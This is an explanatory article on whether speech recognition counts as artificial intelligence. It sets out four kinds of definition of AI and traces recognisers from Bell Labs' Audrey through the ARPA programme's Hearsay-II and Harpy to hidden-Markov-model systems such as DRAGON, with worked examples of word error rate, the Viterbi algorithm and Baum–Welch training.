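# Does speech recognition count as artificial intelligence? From statistical models to neural networks

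## What a speech recogniser does, and what "artificial intelligence" can mean

A speech recogniser is a program that converts speech into written words, a task called speech recognition or transcription. Dictation software and automatic captions depend on it, as do voice assistants, which use further software to act on the words.

Opinion on whether speech recognition is artificial intelligence (AI) has reversed twice. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) launched the field with *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, in which they hoped to find out how to make machines use language. Speech soon became one of the field's goals. According to a project description from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, a group at IBM treated the problem from 1972 as statistical data processing rather than the simulation of reasoning. For years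 afterwards, many people who built speech recognisers distanced themselves from AI. The label has since come back. State Library Victoria's public glossary lists speech recognition among the abilities that make a computer an AI, and *Divination Engines* (Li, 2026) traces today's AI back to attempts to make human speech and language computable.

The task hardly changed in that time. The 2007 draft of the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2007) defined it as mapping an acoustic signal to a string of words, and taught hidden Markov models, a statistical technique, as the dominant method. The January 2026 draft (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) has nearly the same definition and even uses the same garbled telephone call to illustrate errors, but it teaches neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths are adjusted by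 training. Since the task stayed nearly the same, the label must have changed because of the methods, the meaning of "AI", or both.

### The parts of a classical recogniser

The recogniser in the 2007 textbook is a good starting point because each of its parts has a separate job. It first cuts the sound into short frames, usually one every 10 milliseconds. It then turns each frame into a list of about 39 numbers, called features, which record how much energy the sound has in different frequency bands and how that energy is changing. One second of speech becomes 100 frames and some 3,900 numbers.

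The acoustic model scores how well each frame fits each speech sound. Classical systems do this with hidden Markov models and Gaussian mixtures, both from probability theory. A pronunciation dictionary lists every word in the recogniser's vocabulary as a string of speech sounds, so "five" is *f*, *ay*, *v*. In an invented example from Jurafsky and Martin, ten frames score best as *f* at the start, *ay* in the middle and *v* at the end, which makes "five" a good match. A word missing from the dictionary cannot appear in the transcript.

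Sound alone is often not enough to identify the words. Microsoft's *Language Modeling for Speech Recognition* (2004) gives the familiar example of "recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach", which sound about the same. A recogniser can choose between them with a language model, which scores how likely a sequence of words is, regardless of its sound. The classical kind, the n-gram model, uses counts from a large body of text to estimate how often each word follows the one or two words before it, then multiplies those probabilities along the sentence. It has no representation of what the words mean, but it gives "recognise speech" the better score because people say it far more often than "wreck a nice beach".

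The recogniser combines the two scores by a simple rule. It chooses the words W that maximise

P(sound | W) × P(W)

The first term is the probability of this particular sound if the speaker said W, and comes from the acoustic model together with the dictionary. The second is the probability of anyone saying W at all, and comes from the language model. What a user wants is the reverse of the first term, the probability of the words given the sound. Bayes' rule connects them:

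P(W | sound) = P(sound | W) × P(W) / P(sound)

The divisor, P(sound), is the same for every candidate sentence because the recording is the same, so dropping it doesn't change which candidate wins. However, Jurafsky and Martin point out that the remaining product ranks the candidates but is no longer the probability that any of them is right. The best candidate may still be very bad, and a recogniser needs a separate way to detect this.

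They also print the scores from a real recogniser for broadcast news. The speaker had said "it's an area that's naturally sort of mysterious". One rival candidate began "that scenario that's naturally". The scores are logarithms, so the recogniser adds them instead of multiplying them, and a score closer to zero is better.

| Candidate | Acoustic score | Language score | Plain sum | Sum with language score × 15 |
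|---|---|---|---|---|
| it's an area that's naturally… | −7193.53 | −20.25 | −7213.78 | −7497.28 |
| that scenario that's naturally… | −7189.19 | −22.08 | −7211.27 | −7520.39 |

The wrong sentence fits the sound better and would have scored higher on the plain sum that the formula prescribes. The correct sentence comes out ahead because this recogniser gives the language score fifteen times its natural weight. That factor is a practical adjustment that does not follow from Bayes' rule, and working recognisers have always relied on such tuning as well as theory.

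The last step is to search for the sentence with the highest score. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 3.2 × 10²¹ sequences of five words, far too many to score one by one. The recogniser therefore works through the recording frame by frame, extending the partial sentences that score well and dropping those that score too far below the best. Jurafsky and Martin cite an estimate that keeping 5 to 10% of the possibilities is enough.

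### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recogniser is its word error rate. An evaluator lines up the output with a careful human transcript, counts the substituted, deleted and inserted words, and divides the total by the number of words spoken. If several alignments are possible, the evaluator uses the one with the fewest errors.

Suppose someone says "recognise speech with this machine" and the program writes "wreck a nice speech with machine".

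| Spoken | recognise | – | – | speech | with | this | machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output** | wreck | a | nice | speech | with | – | machine |
| **Error** | substitution | insertion | insertion | | | deletion | |

That makes one substitution, two insertions and one deletion. Four errors over five spoken words give a word error rate of 80%, even though the recogniser got three of the five words right. The rate is high because inserted words count as errors but not as spoken words, which is also why it can exceed 100%.

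The measure also counts every wrong word equally, however much it changes the meaning. If the speaker says "the meeting is on Tuesday", writing "a" for "the" gives an error rate of 20%, and so does writing "Thursday" for "Tuesday". Jurafsky and Martin report that researchers generally agree a weighted measure would be better but have struggled to find one that suits every use. Evaluators also standardise both texts before counting errors, for instance by removing "um" or treating "I'm" and "I am" as equal. Two published rates are comparable only if the texts were standardised in the same way.

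### Transcription and understanding

Word error rate measures only transcription, whereas speech understanding also requires working out what the speaker means or wants. A dictation program has finished once it has transcribed "cancel my Tuesday appointment", but a voice assistant still has to find the right entry in the right calendar and delete it. For systems that hold a dialogue, researchers therefore have a different measure, the concept error rate, which concerns the meaning the system was supposed to extract.

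In people, transcription and understanding are hard to separate. A typist who is unsure whether the boss said "recognise speech" will think about what the letter is about. The n-gram model reaches the same answer from word counts. One can conclude that transcription never needed understanding, and so was never much of a test of intelligence. One can also hold that anything that reliably picks the right words does part of what understanding does for the typist. The program's success is compatible with both views, and the choice between them depends a good deal on what one means by AI.

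### Four kinds of definition

AI has no agreed definition. AI100's *Defining AI*, part of a 2016 Stanford report on the field, suggests that this has probably helped the field to grow. For classifying a dictation program, existing definitions fall into four kinds, based on the task, the method, the field of research or the current frontier.

A task-based definition counts a system as AI if it does "things that would require intelligence if done by humans", as Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, put it (quoted in Rapaport, 2003, *Two Contrasting Definitions of AI*). A person needs to know the language to take dictation, so a dictation program is AI by this definition, whether it dates from 1995 or 2025.

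This kind of definition is too broad. Arithmetic takes intelligence too, so a pocket calculator would qualify. AI100 accepts this and places calculators, thermostats, speech recognition software and animal brains on a single spectrum, where they differ in scale, speed, autonomy and generality. Whether a machine qualifies also depends on how one describes its task. Jurafsky and Martin describe Radio Rex, a 1920s toy in which sound energy at 500 hertz released a celluloid dog on a spring. That is roughly the lowest resonance of the vowel in "Rex", so the dog seemed to come when its owner called. Coming when called sounds like a job for an intelligent animal until one describes it as releasing a spring at 500 hertz. Dictation is a much stronger case than Rex because the program has to cope with sentences that nobody prepared it for, but that argument relies on generality and not on the task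 alone.

Method-based definitions of AI depend on how a program works. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) includes an example from Google, which defines AI as "computer programming that learns and adapts". Other people have used the term for reasoning with explicit rules, and many now use it for neural networks. Whether a dictation program counts as AI therefore depends on which method the definition requires. In the table below, a statistical recogniser is one built from hidden Markov models, Gaussian mixtures and word counts, without any neural network.

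| AI means a system that… | Recogniser built on hand-written rules | Statistical recogniser | Neural recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| reasons with explicit rules | yes | no | no |
| learns from data | no | yes | yes |
| uses a neural network | no | no | yes |

Even these entries are slightly simplified. The statistical recogniser learns its scores from recordings and text, but its designers supply the pronunciation dictionary. The origins of the field do not help to choose a row either, because McCarthy and colleagues listed both rules of reasoning and "neuron nets" among the topics for their summer project.

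Some people would set a stricter test of method and require the machine to work the way a person does. A recogniser that multiplies probabilities a hundred times a second presumably fails that test, but so does most of AI. Krafft and colleagues cite a study by Sweeney, who sorted 996 research works cited in the leading AI textbook by goal. All but nine aimed at correct reasoning or effective behaviour rather than at imitating people.

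A field-based definition avoids such questions by defining AI through the people who work on it. Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2021) write in *An Operational Definition (Annotated)* that AI can be defined by "what AI researchers do". Classifying a dictation program would then depend on who built it, who funded it and where they published. This fits the way universities and funders sort research, but it means that a program can become AI, or cease to be AI, without any change to its code. Some speech recognisers used a search procedure that belonged to two fields. Stack decoding came out of information theory, the mathematics of communication, but it was also an example of A* search, a method that AI researchers had developed for their own problems. According to Jurafsky and Martin, people noticed the link only later.

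Frontier-based definitions reserve the name "AI" for what machines cannot yet do, or have only just begun to do. Rapaport's collection *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"* includes a suggestion by the AI researcher Bertram Raphael, in print by 1971, that AI covers whatever problems people have not yet learned to solve properly with a computer. Rapaport adds that once we know how to solve them, they are no longer AI. The best-known version of the idea is a misquotation. The computer scientist Larry Tesler usually gets the credit for "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but in *CV* he gives the original as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was describing people who define humanity by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who therefore stop calling an ability intelligence once a machine or an animal has it, rather than proposing a way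 to classify software.

If AI is defined as the frontier, the definition gives odd results for transcription. In the rough figures for 2023–24 that Jurafsky and Martin collect, the word error rate is 1.4% for clearly read English audiobooks, 11% for telephone calls between family members, 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones and about 50% for Bengali and Swahili test recordings. Transcribing an audiobook would then have stopped being AI some time ago, while transcribing a noisy dinner would still be AI, even though the same program might do both.

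People who disagree about a recogniser may therefore be using different definitions without noticing. In 2019, Krafft and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and read policy documents. They found that the researchers favoured definitions based on technical function, whereas definitions in the policy documents compared machines with human thinking and behaviour. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) recommends avoiding the word in such debates as far as possible and naming the particular system and its use. That is sound advice for an engineer choosing dictation software, since "a statistical recogniser with a 20,000-word dictionary" is far more informative than "AI". It is less helpful to a business that has to answer a survey question about its use of AI or comply with a law on AI systems, because someone else has already chosen the word.

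## 1952–1976: speech recognition as a project of artificial intelligence

*Automatic Recognition of Spoken Digits* (Davis, Biddulph and Balashek, 1952) described a machine at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, that recognised spoken digits. The paper reported an accuracy of 97 to 99% on telephone-quality speech from a single speaker. To use the machine with anyone else, the engineers first had to analyse that person's voice and adjust the circuit.

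The circuit split the sound into two frequency bands at 900 cycles per second and counted how often the wave in each band crossed zero. More crossings meant a higher main frequency. Vowels differ mainly in two resonances that usually lie on either side of that frequency, so over the course of a word the two counts traced a path typical of the digit. Davis and colleagues had built ten standard patterns into the machine, one per digit, and it selected the one that best matched the new path.

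The press called the machine Audrey, short for automatic digit recogniser. Time described it as an "electronic telephone girl" that matched numbers against patterns "in her memory". By 1955, according to Scientific American's *Ears for Computers*, Audrey could also recognise 16 of the 40 basic sounds of English, but still had a little trouble with speakers other than one of its designers.

Few people would call Audrey intelligent, even though telephone companies employed human operators to do the same job. The machine had only ten possible answers, and hardly any speech sound occurs in more than two or three contexts in the names of the digits. Matching sounds was therefore enough, and knowledge of English would have added almost nothing. Matching sounds is not enough for ordinary conversation, and by the late 1960s it was unclear whether Audrey's successors were getting any closer to recognizing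 it.

### Pierce's letter

John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, wrote in a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, "Whither speech recognition?", that spoken English is in general "simply not recognizable phoneme by phoneme or word by ...". He argued that people follow it because they have a general sense of what the conversation is about and can guess the rest.

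Pierce's best example, which Sadaoki Furui (2015) retells in a Japanese article also called *Whither Speech Recognition?*, is a conversation on a noisy train. A native speaker of English can follow it, but a foreigner who speaks fluent English cannot. Both hear the same sound, so the difference must lie in what they know. Pierce concluded that a machine able to type whatever anyone said would need intelligence and a knowledge of language comparable to a native speaker's. More limited machines were possible, but he saw no sound economic use for them, since keyboards and punched cards worked quite well.

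The train example doesn't show that a machine must hold the missing knowledge in the same form as a person does, and Pierce offered no separate argument for that claim.

Pierce was harsher about the researchers, most of whom, he wrote, behaved like "mad inventors" or "untrustworthy engineers", drawn by glamour and easy money. In Furui's summary, he complained that the work had produced no basic, clear and certain knowledge, and that what researchers called experiments were merely experiences. His opinion carried weight with funders, as he had chaired the committee whose 1966 report ended American funding for machine translation, according to Kube-Dojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*. Bell Labs stopped its research on speech recognition for several years, until Fumitada Itakura, a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, restarted it.

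AI researchers at Stanford drafted a reply in the same year. They agreed that typing out speech in standard English often requires understanding, and admitted that published results were often obscure. But they wrote that nobody yet knew how much speech a machine could transcribe from sound and grammar alone. They also pointed out that the possible gain was large, because people talk four to ten times as fast as they type. Their most useful point was that when people give spoken instructions to a computer, only certain messages make sense, and a program can have the same information as a human listener about which ones they are. This doesn't refute Pierce's claim about general speech, but it means researchers could get around the problem by choosing a task small enough for a program to have the relevant knowledge.

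### The ARPA programme

In 1971, a study group that included the AI pioneer Allen Newell proposed a five-year programme to do this, and ARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid for it. Kube-Dojo lists the first contractors as Carnegie-Mellon University and two companies, Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) and the System Development Corporation (SDC). The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) also took part.

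The group wanted a system by 1976 that would accept connected speech, without pauses between the words, from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room with a good microphone. It should have a vocabulary of 1,000 words and misinterpret fewer than 10% of sentences. Processing could take a few times as long as the speech itself, on a computer that executed 100 million instructions per second. The group also allowed "a highly artificial syntax and highly constrained task", and rated the chance of success as moderate.

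These concessions were central to the plan. Paxton (1977), in *A Framework For Speech Understanding*, explains that the researchers called a system a "speech-understanding system" if it relied heavily on grammar, meaning and context. The programme therefore accepted much of Pierce's diagnosis, and its contractors tried to supply the knowledge he said a recogniser would need, for one narrow subject at a time.

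The error target also concerned understanding, so a system could get words wrong without penalty as long as it identified the right request. In one test, Carnegie-Mellon's Hearsay-II got at least one word wrong in 19% of sentences but produced the wrong database query for only 9%.

### How Hearsay-II worked

Hearsay-II answered spoken questions about a collection of abstracts of AI papers. As Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues (1980) explain in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, the system consisted of about a dozen independent programs, which they called knowledge sources. One proposed syllables from the sound, another looked up words containing those syllables, and another checked whether a string of words was grammatical.

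The knowledge sources communicated through a shared database, the blackboard, rather than calling one another directly. Each could record a hypothesis there, such as "the word *Feldman* occurs here", with its start and end times and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. Each knowledge source had a condition and an action. If a new hypothesis met the condition, the action joined a queue. A scheduler estimated how useful each waiting action would be and ran the most promising one first.

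Erman and colleagues follow the system through the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which took 2.25 seconds to say.

1. The system divided the sound into segments and compared each one with 98 templates of speech sounds.
2. It proposed syllables from the segments and words from the syllables. This produced 90 candidate words, of which only four were right: "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman".
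3. It joined neighbouring words that the grammar allowed side by side. This left four fragments to work from: "are" at the beginning (rated 97), "and Feldman" at the end (90), "eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75).
4. It tried to extend "are". The grammar allowed 292 words to follow, and a comparison with the sound eliminated 277 of them. The best of the remaining 15 was "Reddy" (85), the name of one of the system's designers. The correct word, "any", scored 65.
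5. Because neither word scored high enough to settle the matter, the scheduler switched to the end of the sentence. Of the 100 words that could precede "and Feldman", "Feigenbaum" fitted best. The system then added "by" in front of it, and "any" in front of that.
6. "Any" was also the last word of the fragment "are any", so the system merged the two fragments into a complete sentence. It went on to try rivals such as "are Reddy cited by", found nothing better and stopped.
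7. A final knowledge source converted the sentence into a database command, which narrowed the previous list of papers to those by Feigenbaum and Feldman.

In step 4 the wrong word fitted the sound better than "any", but the system recovered because the rest of the sentence supported the right one. This resembles the guessing that Pierce attributed to human listeners, though here the grammar had already limited the possibilities to questions about a library.

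Erman and colleagues describe their method as "symbolic reasoning as an aid to signal processing". Of all the recognisers in this history, Hearsay-II comes closest to the definition of AI as reasoning with explicit rules, though it did not rely only on hand-written ones. A separate program had estimated the probabilities in its syllable rules from labelled recordings, and Itakura, the engineer who had revived the research at Bell Labs, had devised the formula it used to compare sounds.

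In one experiment, the elaborate scheduling, which ran the most promising actions first, reduced the share of misrecognised sentences to 29%, from 48% when the system ran every available action in rounds. It also took less than half the computing time. For single sounds and syllables, however, selecting promising hypotheses early made the results worse because the ratings were too unreliable, so the designers went back to processing those levels in a fixed order.

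### How Harpy worked

Carnegie-Mellon's other system, Harpy, had the same task, vocabulary and grammar as Hearsay-II and began by analysing the sound in the same way, but it did most of its work before anyone spoke. Lowerre (1976), in *The Harpy speech recognition system*, designed Harpy by comparing two earlier systems from the same university, Hearsay-I and James Baker's DRAGON, and keeping what had worked best in each. The idea of putting all the knowledge into a single network came from DRAGON.

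A toy grammar of six sentences shows how a compiler program built the network. The grammar allows "please help" followed by "me" or "us", and "please show" followed by "me" or "us" and then "everything" or "something". The compiler first turned such a grammar into a map of words, in which every route from start to finish was a permitted sentence. It then replaced each word with a smaller map of its possible pronunciations, and adjusted the joins to allow for how neighbouring words run together. For the full 1,011-word task, the finished network had 15,000 points, each standing for a speech sound, and took 13 hours to compile.

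To recognise a sentence, Harpy looked for the route through this network that best matched the recording. It used the method now known as beam search, which the previous section described in outline:

1. The program keeps a set of partial routes, each with a score for how well it has matched the sound so far.
2. When the next segment of sound arrives, it extends every route in the set to all the points that can come next, and adds the score for the new match.
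3. If several routes lead to the same point, it keeps only the best of them.
4. It finds the best score overall and discards every route that falls short of it by more than a fixed margin, the width of the beam.
5. It repeats this until the recording ends, then reads off the words along the best complete route.

Suppose someone says "please show us something". All six toy sentences share a route through "please". The routes then divide, and those through "help" match the *sh* of "show" badly. After a segment or two they fall outside the margin, and the program drops them. If "help" and "show" sounded alike, both would stay within the margin until later sounds separated them. The program therefore keeps more routes where the sound is ambiguous and fewer where it is clear, without needing a scheduler. In practice, Harpy had to match only about 3% of the network.

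The method's weakness is that the program cannot return to a route it has discarded, so it loses the correct sentence if an early part of that sentence scores badly enough. Harpy's designers chose the margin by trial and error, wide enough to make this rare.

### The final results

Dennis Klatt reviewed the whole programme in 1977. The figures below come from a 1979 comparison that Erman and colleagues reprint. HWIM ("Hear What I Mean") was BBN's system. The branching factor is roughly the average number of words that the grammar allows at each point in a sentence. A semantic error is a sentence that the system misinterpreted.

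| System | Task | Speakers | Test sentences | Branching factor | Semantic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | document retrieval | 5 | 184 | 33 | 5% |
| Hearsay-II | document retrieval | 1 | 22 | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% |
| HWIM | travel planning | 3 | 124 | 196 | 56% |
| SDC | data retrieval | 1 | 54 | 105 | 76% |

SRI has no entry because its system ran only with a simulated word recogniser. Harpy was the only system that clearly met the targets. It needed 28 million instructions per second of speech, well under the limit of about 300 million. Even so, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy puts its cost at about $5 per sentence, which was too much for everyday use.

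The table is a poor guide to whether BBN's and SDC's recognisers were worse than Carnegie-Mellon's, because the BBN and SDC grammars allowed several times as many words at each point. A test of Hearsay-II on 34 sentences indicates how much that can matter. It misinterpreted 11.8% of the sentences with a tight grammar and all 1,011 words, but 20.6% with a looser grammar, even though the vocabulary had been reduced to 250 words.

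Harpy and Hearsay-II are easier to compare, since they shared a task and a grammar. But Hearsay-II's 9% error rate represents only two mistakes in 22 sentences, and one fewer would have matched Harpy's rate. Reddy gives a higher error rate for Hearsay-II, 16% on about 100 sentences from its training data, so Harpy probably was more accurate. Harpy was certainly faster, by a factor of 2 to 20.

### Why Harpy's win mattered

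Hearsay-II reflected a view many AI researchers then held, that solving a hard problem takes many kinds of expertise and good judgement about which to apply next. Harpy performed better than Hearsay-II, although during recognition it only added up scores along routes through a table.

Erman and colleagues suggest three reasons why Harpy did better. It was so efficient that it could keep unpromising candidates for longer, so it discarded the right answer less often. It had better rules for how words run together, which they call an accident of the two systems' histories. Its developers had also tested and tuned it far more, partly because each test took little computation. Only the efficiency comes directly from the design, though the efficiency also made the extra testing easier. Because these causes are mixed together, we cannot tell from the contest how much the architecture contributed.

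Harpy still relied on knowledge of language. The grammar compiled into its network had categories such as "Author" and "Year" where an ordinary grammar would have "noun", so every route contained facts about the task. People had done the reasoning beforehand, and the compiler had worked out its consequences. Harpy's success shows that, for a small and fixed set of sentences, a program need not reason about that knowledge during recognition. But Harpy could only return a sentence that its grammar allowed, whatever the speaker had said, whereas the designers of Hearsay-II wanted their system to cope with sentences outside any predefined language. Erman and colleagues also expected that richer kinds of knowledge would be hard to fit into Harpy's network, which grew quickly as the language became more complex.

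At the time, Harpy counted as AI despite its simplicity. Newell held that almost all the basic methods of intelligent systems were "some variation of search", which includes beam search. He also analysed Harpy as a possible model of how people understand speech. Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI research in which a five-year prediction had come true on time and within budget. At the field's international conference in 1977, Newell and other leading researchers sat on a panel about what AI and speech understanding had to offer each other (Walker, Erman and colleagues, 1977, *Speech Understanding and AI/AI and Speech Understanding*). On a field-based definition, then, both Carnegie-Mellon systems were AI. IBM's work at the time relied much less on restrictive grammars and knowledge of a task, and people in the field already called that approach speech recognition, as distinct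 from speech understanding.

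## 1972–1995: hidden Markov models and Gaussian mixtures

Harpy added up scores along routes through a network. Statistical recognisers did much the same, but their scores were probabilities, which training programs increasingly estimated from recordings and text. Young (2013), in *Statistical Modelling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)*, a review from around 2001, credits Fred Jelinek's group at IBM with laying the foundations in the 1970s. James Baker built a closely related system at Carnegie-Mellon in the same years. By the time Juang and Rabiner (1991) of Bell Labs explained the method to statisticians in *Hidden Markov Models for Speech Recognition*, it had become predominant.

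### States, transitions and output densities

A speaker's lips, jaw and tongue rarely change position drastically more than about ten times a second, but a recogniser typically takes 100 frames a second, so several frames in a row tend to sound alike. A hidden Markov model (HMM) represents each stretch of similar frames by a state. A speech sound usually has three states, roughly for its beginning, middle and end, and a word is a chain of its sounds' states.

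Two sets of numbers define the model. The transition probability *a*ᵢⱼ is the probability that a model in state *i* moves to state *j* at the next frame. In speech, the model can usually only stay in the same state or advance to the next one. The output density *b*ⱼ(*y*) measures how likely a frame with features *y* is when the model is in state *j*. Because the features are continuous, this is a density rather than a probability and can exceed 1, but a recogniser only needs to compare densities with one another.

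The states are hidden because a recording contains only the sound. Nothing in it marks the frame at which *f* ends and *ay* begins. If we did know which state each frame came from, the score of the whole recording would be a simple product of one output density per frame and one transition probability per step:

P(frames, path) = *b*(frame 1) × *a*(step 1→2) × *b*(frame 2) × *a*(step 2→3) × *b*(frame 3) × …

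This invented example uses a model with two states and a recording of three frames. The path must start in state 1 and end in state 2. At each step, the model stays in state 1 with probability 0.6 or advances to state 2 with probability 0.4, and once in state 2 it stays there. The output densities are as follows.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| State 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

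Only two paths are possible, depending on whether the model advances after the first frame or after the second:

- Path 1-1-2 scores 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.0288.
- Path 1-2-2 scores 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.036.

We don't know which path produced the sound, so the recording's score under this model is the sum of the two paths' scores, 0.0648. This sum is P(sound | W), which the acoustic model contributes to the choice of words.

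### The forward and Viterbi algorithms

Listing every path soon becomes impossible. If a model has five states and can move between any two of them, one second of speech allows 5¹⁰⁰ paths, a number with 70 digits. The forward algorithm gets the same sum with about 2,500 multiplications. It relies on the fact that the next step depends only on the current state, so all paths that have reached the same state can share one running total. In the example it works like this:

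1. At frame 1 the model must be in state 1, so state 1 has a total of 0.5 and state 2 has 0.
2. At frame 2, both states can only follow state 1. State 1 gets 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12, and state 2 gets 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06.
3. At frame 3, state 2 can follow either state. The algorithm adds the two routes into it, 0.12 × 0.4 + 0.06 × 1 = 0.108, and multiplies the result by the output density of 0.6. That gives 0.0648, the same total as before.

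The Viterbi algorithm finds the single best path. It goes through the same steps, but where several routes meet, it keeps the best one instead of adding them up. At frame 3, the routes into state 2 score 0.048 and 0.06. The algorithm keeps 0.06, multiplies it by 0.6 to get 0.036, and stores a pointer to the state that route came from. Following the pointers back from the end gives the path 1-2-2. Harpy also kept only the best route to each point in its network.

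A recogniser for single words can have a separate model for each word, run the forward algorithm on all of them and choose the word with the highest total probability. For continuous speech, designers join the word models into one large network. Each state belongs to a particular sound in a particular word, so the Viterbi path gives the words and their start times. The result only approximates the most probable sentence, because a sentence's probability is the sum over all its paths and the Viterbi algorithm uses only the best one. In the example, the best path accounts for 56% of the sum.

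### Baum–Welch training

To estimate the numbers in a model, one would like to know which frames belong to which state. But finding that out takes a model. The Baum–Welch algorithm, which the mathematician Leonard Baum and colleagues published between 1966 and 1972, gets around this by alternating between the two:

1. Start with rough values for all the transition probabilities and output densities.
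2. Take a training recording with its transcript, and chain together the states for the words in the transcript.
3. Combine a forward pass with a similar pass that runs backwards from the end, and calculate what share of each frame belongs to each state.
4. Re-estimate the model's numbers from these shares, over all the recordings.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new values until they hardly change.

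In the two-state example, path 1-1-2 supplies 44% of the total score and path 1-2-2 the other 56%. Frame 2 therefore counts as 0.44 of a frame for state 1 and 0.56 of a frame for state 2. The new average features of state 1 are a weighted average of frame 1, with a weight of 1, and frame 2, with a weight of 0.44. The model left state 1 once and stayed in it an expected 0.44 times, so the new probability of staying is 0.44 / 1.44 = 0.31, down from 0.6. A single recording would give a poor estimate, but a real system adds up these fractional counts from thousands of sentences.

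Each round of training makes the recordings at least as probable under the model as before. The algorithm may stop at a solution that is only locally the best, though Juang and Rabiner report that this caused no serious problems in practice. Developers only had to supply the words spoken in each recording. This was a great advantage, because marking where each sound begins and ends would have been impractical for large collections.

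### Gaussian mixtures

Early HMM systems simplified the output densities by sorting frames into classes. IBM's recogniser compared each frame with 200 reference frames and replaced it with the label of the nearest one, so each state needed only a table of 200 probabilities. This lost information, because rather different frames could get the same label. Juang, Rabiner and colleagues (1985) at Bell Labs instead scored the features directly with a Gaussian mixture model (GMM). In tests on digits spoken by a wide range of talkers, the new recogniser made significantly fewer errors than their earlier label-based one.

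A Gaussian is the familiar bell curve, with a mean μ for its centre and a variance for its width. A GMM is a weighted sum of several of them:

*b*ⱼ(*y*) = *c*₁ N(*y*; μ₁, Σ₁) + *c*₂ N(*y*; μ₂, Σ₂) + … + *c*_M N(*y*; μ_M, Σ_M)

Here N is the height of a bell curve at *y*, the Σs are the variances, and the weights *c* add up to 1. Each state *j* has its own weights, means and variances. Baum–Welch training estimates all of them by dividing each frame among the states and their curves.

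One bell curve is usually not enough because different speakers and accents produce separate clusters of values. Suppose that 70% of speakers produce a value near 2 for some feature and the rest produce a value near 6, with a variance of 1 in each group. The mixture 0.7 N(*y*; 2, 1) + 0.3 N(*y*; 6, 1) has a density of 0.054 at 4, halfway between the clusters. A single bell curve with the same overall mean and variance has a density of 0.178 there, so it would give a good score to a value that hardly any speaker produces. With enough curves, a mixture can approximate a density of almost any shape.

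Designers normally gave each Gaussian a separate variance for each of the 39 or so features in a frame and ignored how the features vary together, which kept the number of parameters down. Young puts a typical large system at 5,000 to 10,000 states with 10 to 32 Gaussians each. With 39 means and 39 variances per Gaussian, such a system still has between 4 and 25 million parameters.

### Sounds in context and three-word language models

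There are thousands of states because the same speech sound varies with the sounds around it. Young's example is the vowel in "mood" and "cool", which is written the same way in a dictionary but sounds very different because of the surrounding consonants. Most large systems therefore had a separate model, called a triphone, for each combination of a sound and its two neighbours. With 45 basic sounds there are about 91,000 such combinations, and many never occur in the training recordings.

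The usual solution was to let similar triphones share states. A program starts with all versions of, say, the middle state of one vowel, and splits them into groups using questions about the neighbouring sounds, such as whether the preceding one is a nasal. At each split it selects the question that makes the training recordings most probable. The same questions can place a triphone that never occurred in training into a group, which gives it a usable model. The system still relied on linguistic knowledge, since people had drawn up the list of sounds, the dictionary and the questions, but the data determined which questions were used.

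The language model learned from text in a simpler way. The most common kind was the trigram model, an n-gram model that looks back two words:

P(W) = product over all words of P(word | the two preceding words)

If a collection of text contains "my Tuesday" 200 times, and "appointment" follows it 30 times, the estimated probability that "appointment" comes next is 30 / 200 = 0.15.

Most possible word sequences never appear in the training text. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word sequences, and even a text of 100 million words can contain at most one in 80,000 of them. Plain counting would give "my Tuesday dentist" a probability of zero if it was missing from the text, and one zero in the product would rule out the whole sentence. Designers therefore lowered the estimates for observed sequences slightly and shared the freed probability among the unobserved ones. To set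 the share for "dentist" after "my Tuesday", the model backed off to the count for "Tuesday dentist" and, if that was also zero, to how common "dentist" was on its own.

Trigrams also complicate the search. Two partial sentences that have reached the same word can no longer share a running score if the word before it differs, because the next word's probability depends on both words. Many systems therefore searched in several passes. A quick pass with simple models reduced the possibilities to a network of plausible words, and a slower pass with better models chose among them.

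### DRAGON, Tangora and Sphinx

*Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Baker, 1975) described DRAGON, one of the first recognisers to use HMMs. Baker treated grammar, pronunciation and sound as layers of the same kind of model and combined them into a single network, an idea that Harpy later adopted. The Viterbi algorithm can search such a network completely.

James Baker tested DRAGON on 102 utterances by one speaker. They came from five tasks, including chess moves and commands for a program that analysed speech, with vocabularies of 24 to 194 words. Bruce Lowerre, who later designed Harpy, ran the same utterances through Hearsay-I, with its semantic component switched off because DRAGON had none. DRAGON recognised 83% of the words, compared with 55% for Hearsay-I, and got 49% of the utterances completely right, compared with 31%.

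The widest gap was on the 194-word task, where DRAGON recognised 84% of the words and Hearsay-I only 33%. That comparison favoured DRAGON, whose developer had used training sentences from this task while Hearsay-I's developers had not. But on two tasks where Hearsay-I had the advantage, DRAGON still recognised ten percentage points more of the words. DRAGON was slower because it searched the entire network. It took 48 to 174 times as long as the utterance, several times longer than Hearsay-I.

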